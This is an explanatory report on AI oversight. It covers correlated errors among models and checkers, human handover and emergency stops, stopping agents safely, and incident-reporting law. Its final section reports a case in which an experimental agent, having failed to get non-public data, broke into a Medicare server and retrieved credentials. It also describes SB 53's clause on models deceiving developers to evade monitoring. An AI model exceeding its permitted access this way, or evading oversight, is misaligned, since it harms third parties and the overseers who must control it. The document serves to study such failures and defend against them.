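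Redundancy and independent checks work best if programs written separately also fail separately. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted, and then ran on a million more.

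Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but computer rounding causes errors in borderline cases. The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

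Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

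They also tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is particularly good at removing an outlier like that. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had the same problem.

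The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs by different agents and in different languages contained this error, and a vote among programs cannot correct an error that most of them share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model to be unconventional made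 almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most needed.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. Models from different companies are presumably trained on much of the same text, so their errors may not be independent.

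*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, but this result suggests that their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

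Taking a majority vote among models is much less useful when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often in the minority.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is really worth. For a panel of *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the number is

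*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

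Average correlations can still make a group of models look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could therefore score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it represents only 17 problems, and the overlap was smaller if the answer key was wrong for any of them. But it suggests that testing models in pairs can miss problems on which they all fail.

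People's errors may be less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

### A better checker or a more different one?

When one model checks another, choosing a checker from a different family may do little to reduce the errors that both miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. In one version of the test, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

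Their formula helps explain why. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then both accept it with probability

*p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will accept the same false statement 8.8% of the time. Halving the correlation reduces this to 6.4%, while halving the checker's error rate reduces it to 5.6%. When models make many mistakes, making the checker more accurate therefore prevents more shared errors than making it less similar to the first model.

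When errors are rare, as they should be in safety systems, the checker's independence matters more than its accuracy. If a model and its checker are each wrong once in 1,000 times and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they are wrong together about once in 10,000 times. Halving the correlation cuts this rate by about half, while halving the checker's error rate cuts it by less than a third.

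Checking a worked solution may also be easier than judging a statement alone, because the checker can follow the steps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checks by a model from another family improved the results more than checks by the same model or one from the same family, and the benefit was greatest in mathematics and logic. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from their own family, presumably because it resembled their own reasoning.

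A checker helps much less when it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, and a checker accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, about 92% of the accepted answers will be right. If the checker shares most of the model's mistakes and accepts 80% of wrong solutions, only 73% will be right, barely more than the 70% without a check.

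In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a strong model from another company raised this to 56.7%. A cheaper, weaker model from another company did no better as a reviewer than the original model. Two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may not come from using two different models. The study was small and done by one person, who could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

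### What a second model can and cannot add

Suppose the provider of the police software adds a second model, and the software labels a complaint as false only if both models agree. Each model wrongly labels one in 200 of the 20,000 genuine complaints received each year, which makes 100 errors. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same complaint only once every two years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, this would happen about 30 times a year. The second model would therefore prevent about 70 of the 100 errors, which is well worth having but fewer than the 99 or more that multiplying the error rates would suggest.

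Requiring both models to agree before dismissing a complaint also means that the police would investigate more false complaints. If each model recognises 80% of false complaints, the pair might agree on as few as 64% of them. The requirement is probably still right here, because ignoring a real victim is worse than wasting police time. As with the Swedish railway signals, a disagreement leads to the safer result.

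Adding a second model doesn't justify a claim that the system hardly ever fails. If a provider tests each model on 300 genuine complaints and finds no errors, it can conclude with 95% confidence that each is wrong less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two figures to get one in 10,000 would assume that the models' errors are independent, which the studies did not find. To show directly that both models are wrong together less than once in 10,000 times, the provider would need about 30,000 genuine complaints without a shared error.

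Some errors can be found without a second opinion. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

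For those errors, the provider needs a different kind of check, as in a nuclear plant. Simplex, for example, backs up a neural network with a simple verified controller instead of another network. The police software could have a fixed rule that sends every complaint mentioning violence to an officer, whatever the models conclude. The rule would miss a victim who describes an attack in unusual words, but it does not depend on anything the models learned. The officer's judgement is also probably more independent than another model's, especially if the officer reads the complaint before seeing the label.

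## Handing over to a person and stopping the system

The term "human oversight", as most AI guidelines use it, covers a police officer who reads a complaint before seeing the software's label, a driver who takes the wheel when an automated car signals a handover, and a worker who presses a stop button because a robot arm is swinging the wrong way. These jobs need different amounts of time, information and skill, and someone who is good at one may be bad at another.

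### Approving, taking over and stopping

| Job | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The system waits, but the queue grows | What the system proposes, and some independent way to check it | Enough expertise to recognise a bad proposal |
| Taking over on request | The machine's situation sets a deadline | What is happening right now | The ability to do the task by hand, often in difficult conditions |
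| Stopping the system | Less time than the harm takes to occur | That something is wrong, and that stopping is safe | Very little |

The pharmacist who approves the medicines agent's larger orders has no deadline for any single order, but if 30 arrive each morning and the pharmacist has half an hour, that leaves an average of one minute for each. A driver who takes over from a car may have only seconds, and has to handle whatever the car could not. A warehouse worker can stop a cart without knowing how to steer it.

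Handing over to a person and stopping the system can also depend on each other. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its guide to human oversight. If a failed sensor makes the AI propose the wrong dose, a doctor who checks the dose can catch the mistake. A stop button would also prevent the injection, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after several hours without insulin. The stop is therefore safe only if it includes a handover to the patient, who must know that the pump has stopped and be able to inject insulin by hand.

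### What the AI documents require

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to notice malfunctions and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article does not require a system to signal when it needs human help, so it covers approving a system's output and stopping the system much better than taking over from it.

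The article sets no time limit for any of this and requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". AESIA reads the stop requirement as calling for a mechanism to deactivate the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. A procedure could be a phone call to the IT department. That may be enough for a hiring tool, whose rejections can wait until someone answers, but not for an insulin pump.

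For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people looking at the same blurry picture will probably make some of the same mistakes, as two models do, so the second check adds less protection than it seems to. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule for police and border control, which are among the most obvious uses of the technology, if they consider it disproportionate.

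The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, should make the article more precise. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists three categories of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses cover how quickly a person has to react, overload, and cases where nobody could technically intervene in time. Automatic emergency braking would be one such case. Another clause covers testing for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

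The draft also treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state as separate functions. In the hospital software that ranks emergency patients, a nurse might ignore a ranking, replace it with another, or restore a patient's earlier place in the queue. A screen could easily let the nurse ignore a ranking without offering a way to replace or reverse it. VDE notes that the hospital, as the user of the system, would have to make sure the people it assigns are competent.

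Controllability is the technical side of handover and stopping. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), gives two conditions for it. The system has to show its state to whoever controls it, and accept and carry out that controller's instructions. A system that cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because its connection has failed, is in an "out of control state". The specification also classes every uncertain state as unsafe, which is a strict but sensible rule for anyone designing a handover.

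The controller in TS 8200 can be a person or another system, so a product could meet both conditions without involving a person. ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance specifically on human oversight, was still a draft in DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

The voluntary NIST framework calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance does not fit their intended use, and for people responsible for those mechanisms. The OECD's principle on overriding and decommissioning systems is similar. Neither text distinguishes between systems that can safely stop at any moment and those that can't.

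### Emergency stops on machines

Machine builders make that distinction. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, has three *stop categories*:

- In category 0, the machine loses power at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that a robot arm may leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can.
- In category 1, the machine keeps its power until it has come to a controlled stop, and then loses it. The arm stays on its path.
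- In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

Designers choose among these categories based on a risk assessment, according to Schneider Electric. An arm holding a tray of acid should probably make a controlled stop, since a sudden jerk could spill the acid. But a controlled stop relies on the control system, which may be the part that has failed. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 for faults in the safety-related parts of its controls. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies. This is because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

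ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition, lists requirements such as a red button on a yellow background and protection against pressing it by accident. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the main ways of reducing risk. Unlike a fence that keeps people away from the robot, it works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time.

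Article 14 is broadly consistent with this because it aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. A provider who offers a stop button as the main protection against a dangerous output would be using an approach that machine builders abandoned long ago.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) has the most detailed rules for a handover. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, and it has applied since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Amendments raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The system may run only on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

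When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual signal, with a sound or a vibration, and switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. It continues to drive.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration if it did not start with one.
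3. If the driver has not taken over after at least 10 seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and brings itself to a stop.

At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to signal the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before that point. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately.

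The car also has to check that somebody is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the belt. Otherwise it checks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must detect at least two within the last 30 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after giving two such signs, the car might take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, issue a transition demand and wait another 10. It could drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres, before it begins to stop.

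That is acceptable only because the car can still drive during those 55 seconds. Under the regulation, the driver is the preferred fallback and the automatic stop is the final one. A design that copies the transition demand without the automatic stop leaves out the part that makes the handover safe. The driver's power to override is also limited, since the car may weaken or suppress a steering or pedal input that it predicts will cause an imminent collision.

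Drivers' duties are less clear. The Scottish Law Commission concluded that drivers need not monitor the road while the car drives itself, and need not respond to an event unless the car issues a transition demand. SAE, however, holds that a driver should respond to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The Commission's rule is easier to follow, but it relies entirely on the car to detect failures.

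On 24 June 2026, a UN forum went further by adopting what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety argument and on-road monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

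The accompanying guidance separates features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that both must aim to stop in a safe place when the car leaves the conditions it can handle. China's own mandatory standard, published in July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a car that relies on a fallback user must perform an automatic manoeuvre if that person fails to take over.

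### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured non-urgent handovers in a simulator, where 26 drivers were asked either to watch the automated system or to read a newspaper. Drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control when watching and about 6.1 seconds when reading. The spread matters more than the medians for a safety rule. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and ten seconds was enough for most drivers but not all.

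Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, published in 2019. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, considerably shorter than in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, probably in part because many of the studies used emergencies, in which people react faster. Drivers who held a phone or another device took longer. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off its own screens, but this doesn't stop a driver from using a phone or reading a newspaper.

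These figures are also an imperfect measure of readiness, because most studies measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, which can happen before the driver understands the traffic. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. Regulation 157 requires the system to check whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, but a driver can look in a mirror without noticing a motorcycle.

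Drivers may react differently in a simulator than on the road. Volunteers know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, so they are probably more alert than a commuter after many uneventful trips. But they may also react more slowly because nobody can get hurt. iTeh's *ISO/TR 21959-1:2020* (2020) describes an ISO report on how to assess drivers who must be ready to take over, and it states that experts do not agree on some of the methods.

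### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why practice on the road won't fix this. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch a system that almost always works and take over when it doesn't.

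Bainbridge pointed out that only watching an automatic system is a bad way to prepare to take it over. Manual skills fade without use, and operators learn little about how a process behaves if they don't work with it. People also can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to work out the state of the plant under pressure, in an unusual situation that the automatic controls couldn't handle. The best automatic systems therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

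In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had more than four minutes, far longer than any driver gets, but they put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing and lacked practice in flying it by hand at high altitude.

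*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers driver assistance systems, acknowledges that the better such a system works, the less drivers supervise it over time.

### People who supervise AI

Something similar happens to doctors who use AI. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. All of them were qualified to do the task alone and had the image in front of them.

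There is also some evidence that skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's prediction, but the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

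*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination gained most when the people were better at the task than the AI. If this pattern holds, a human check should become less useful as AI improves, at least on tasks where the AI is already ahead.

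Approving an agent's actions is also difficult because there are so many of them. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, rather than simply becoming complacent. It is unknown whether they catch as many serious mistakes this way, because a user may interrupt the agent only because they changed their mind.

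### When a person is a good fallback

People who favour human control reasonably reply that automation handles the situations its designers thought of, and a person can sometimes handle the others. In January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York. The pilots landed it on the Hudson River, which no automatic system on the aircraft could have chosen to do, and everyone survived. The failure of other pilots over the Atlantic was therefore not a good reason to remove pilots from aircraft.

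The pilots over New York were already awake, trained and in charge of the aircraft, and those conditions are worth designing for. A person can be a good fallback if someone is available, even a slow responder can meet the deadline, that person can see what is going on and has practised recently, and the system does something safe if nobody answers. The medicines agent easily meets the time condition because the hospital's reserve of 120 vials gives the pharmacist a full day to respond, far longer than a car on a motorway can allow.

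A system can give a person information before it asks them to take over. Draft guidance on the new UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the car continuously show the fallback user what they need to know to take over, for example through the colour of the dashboard. Similarly, an agent could give a pharmacist a daily list of medicines that are close to running out, whether or not it needs help.

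Practice is harder to arrange when errors are rare. If a pharmacist checks 30 orders a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a real error comes up about once a month. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The method also measures how well users catch errors. A pharmacist who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a true detection rate of roughly 67% to 89%. The hospital must make sure that the ten missed errors never reach a supplier and that staff don't assume every strange order is a test.

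### Stopping an agent in mid-task

An agent can be stopped between any two steps of its task. Suppose the medicines agent is recording a transfer of 20 vials from the surgical ward to intensive care. It subtracts 20 from the surgical ward's stock and then adds 20 to intensive care's. If somebody stops it after the subtraction, the records are 20 vials short, although the vials are still on a shelf.

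Database engineers solved this problem long ago, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 includes two of their terms. An *atomic operation* either happens completely or does not happen at all. A *transaction* is a set of related operations that has this property, among others. If the two changes form one transaction, the database discards the subtraction when the addition never arrives.

Designers still have to decide how much to put into one transaction. If an agent has 50 transfers to make and each takes two seconds, putting them all in a single transaction takes 100 seconds. Someone who stops the agent partway must either wait for the transaction to finish or lose the work already done. With 50 separate transactions, the wait is at most two seconds, but some transfers may be done and others not. That is harmless if each transfer makes sense alone, but not if two of them are halves of a swap.

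The method doesn't work for the supplier's website, because it is outside the hospital's database. If the agent is stopped after it sends an order but before the confirmation arrives, nobody at the hospital knows whether the order went through. The agent should write "sending order 117" in a log before it sends the order, and "order 117 confirmed" afterwards. A pharmacist who finds only the first entry knows to ask the supplier about order 117. If the supplier rejects duplicate order numbers, the pharmacist can send order 117 again instead.

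The stop categories for machines are a useful model for stopping the agent. In a controlled stop, as in category 1, the hospital tells the agent to start nothing new and gives it 60 seconds to finish its current transaction. A separate program then cancels its passwords. If the agent is doing damage or no longer follows instructions, the program should cancel the passwords immediately, as in category 0, and staff can use the log to repair the unfinished work. A pause that leaves the passwords valid, similar to category 2, is fine for maintenance but a poor choice in an emergency.

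Cancelling the agent's passwords does not end everything it has started. A standing order keeps bringing vials every day, and a program the agent launched on another computer may keep running. The hospital needs a list of these orders and programs, and somebody with a separate login who can cancel them, because the agent no longer can. The hospital could test this by stopping the agent at a random moment on a quiet day and checking whether the staff can account for every vial and order.

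## Reporting failures and recovering from them

After the hospital has stopped its medicines agent and accounted for every vial, it still needs to know what went wrong before it switches the agent back on. Other hospitals that use the same agent may have the same problem without having noticed. Suppose a supplier changed its product codes, and the agent ordered vancomycin at double strength. Recovering from this takes six steps:

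1. *Watch.* A pharmacist unpacking the delivery notices the wrong strength.
2. *Contain.* The hospital stops the agent and locks the vials away.
3. *Tell.* It warns any wards that already have some of the vials. It also informs the agent's provider, who warns other hospitals.
4. *Investigate.* The provider uses the agent's logs to find out why it accepted the new codes.
5. *Correct.* The provider changes the agent so that it rejects codes it doesn't know.
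6. *Feed back.* The hazard analysis gave this failure a probability score of 2 out of 10. The team raises the score and checks whether other suppliers could cause the same error.

Correcting a system too soon after a failure can ruin the investigation. Once the provider has retrained it, the error may be impossible to reproduce. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore forbids providers to alter a system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Providers can avoid most of this problem by keeping a copy of the old version and its logs.

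### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

An *incident* is an event in which a system causes harm or could easily have done so. A *near miss* is an incident that causes no harm, either through luck or because a later safeguard works. The double-strength vials were a near miss because the pharmacist caught them.

The term *serious incident* has two conflicting meanings. In international aviation rules, an event that kills or seriously injures someone is an accident, and a serious incident is an event that very nearly became one. In the AI Act, the harm must have happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

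- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers don't have to decide whether a missed pedestrian or a cheating agent counts as a malfunction, because the definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to the harm. The definition is also broad because it includes harm caused "indirectly". The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that in the European Commission's draft guidance, a wrong medical analysis by an AI system counts even if the harm occurs only after a doctor acts on it.

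The draft, which the European Commission (2025) opened to consultation, aims to align with the OECD's framework for AI incidents wherever possible. The OECD also tracks events that could plausibly have led to harm. It calls them "AI hazards", although a hazard in the engineering sense is not an event. They include near misses, which Article 73 does not cover.

### Who has to report what, and when

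Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. The deadlines are the same as for medical devices: 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most urgent cases. Providers can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, which signatories must report within 5 days.

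California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
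- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind of event is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so SB 53 covers one narrow type of near miss.

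In 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. It advises providers to classify incidents by type and severity, prepare a response plan, monitor their services and review each incident afterwards. The guide is voluntary, but China also has binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, with by far the shortest deadlines. These rules apply to the operator of the affected network, whether or not AI is involved.

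| Rule | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | 1 to 4 hours for most network operators, if the incident is grave enough | Since November 2025 |
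| China, guide for generative AI | Voluntary | Since 2025 |

Article 73 has probably applied formally since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the postponement covers the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. Until those provisions apply, Article 73 has no systems to cover. The duty for general-purpose models took effect earlier, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

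Most of these deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of the incident, so they may never start for a company that doesn't monitor its systems. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use.

### The Medicare breach

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's account that in June 2026 it was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model should have used published statistics but had trouble finding them.

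An agent running the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way to run commands on a server of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

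Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
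| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been informed | 92 |

Nearly two thirds of the delay before the email was due to a failure to monitor. The agent's failed attempt on the statistics agency was a near miss, and an alarm for attempts to bypass access controls might have stopped the agent before it reached Services Australia. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. The review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, including the statistics agency.

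Services Australia did not learn of the vulnerability until September, so it could not fix it before then. OpenAI's agent had stopped using it, but a criminal could have found and exploited it. This risk was probably the most dangerous consequence of the delay, though the breach itself did little damage.

OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon acknowledged that telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate.

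According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company waited 29 days after recording the breach to send the email because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the wait, the email was inaccurate. It stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

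*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but also found that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. A reporting deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened the nine days it took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office.

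OpenAI has since restricted its research models' network access, expanded monitoring and promised to report such incidents immediately. For the last step, a hazard analysis of any similar training setup should now cover the case where a question's answer is not public, because the agent kept looking for an answer after it had run out of permitted ways to find one.

### What each law would have required

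None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything.

Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been fully in force, because the model was not a high-risk system on the EU market and the breach happened outside the EU.

Whether Article 55 required OpenAI to report the breach is harder to decide. If the duty covered the model, and the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, the report was due by about 17 August, five days after the latest date on which OpenAI can have learned of the breach. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this was internal research on a model it never meant to sell. Australia could reply that the conditions were real-world because the agent broke into a real government server. *Beyond Training*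 (Ansari, 2026) cites research finding that the Act covers internally deployed AI with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how these duties apply to a model in operation.

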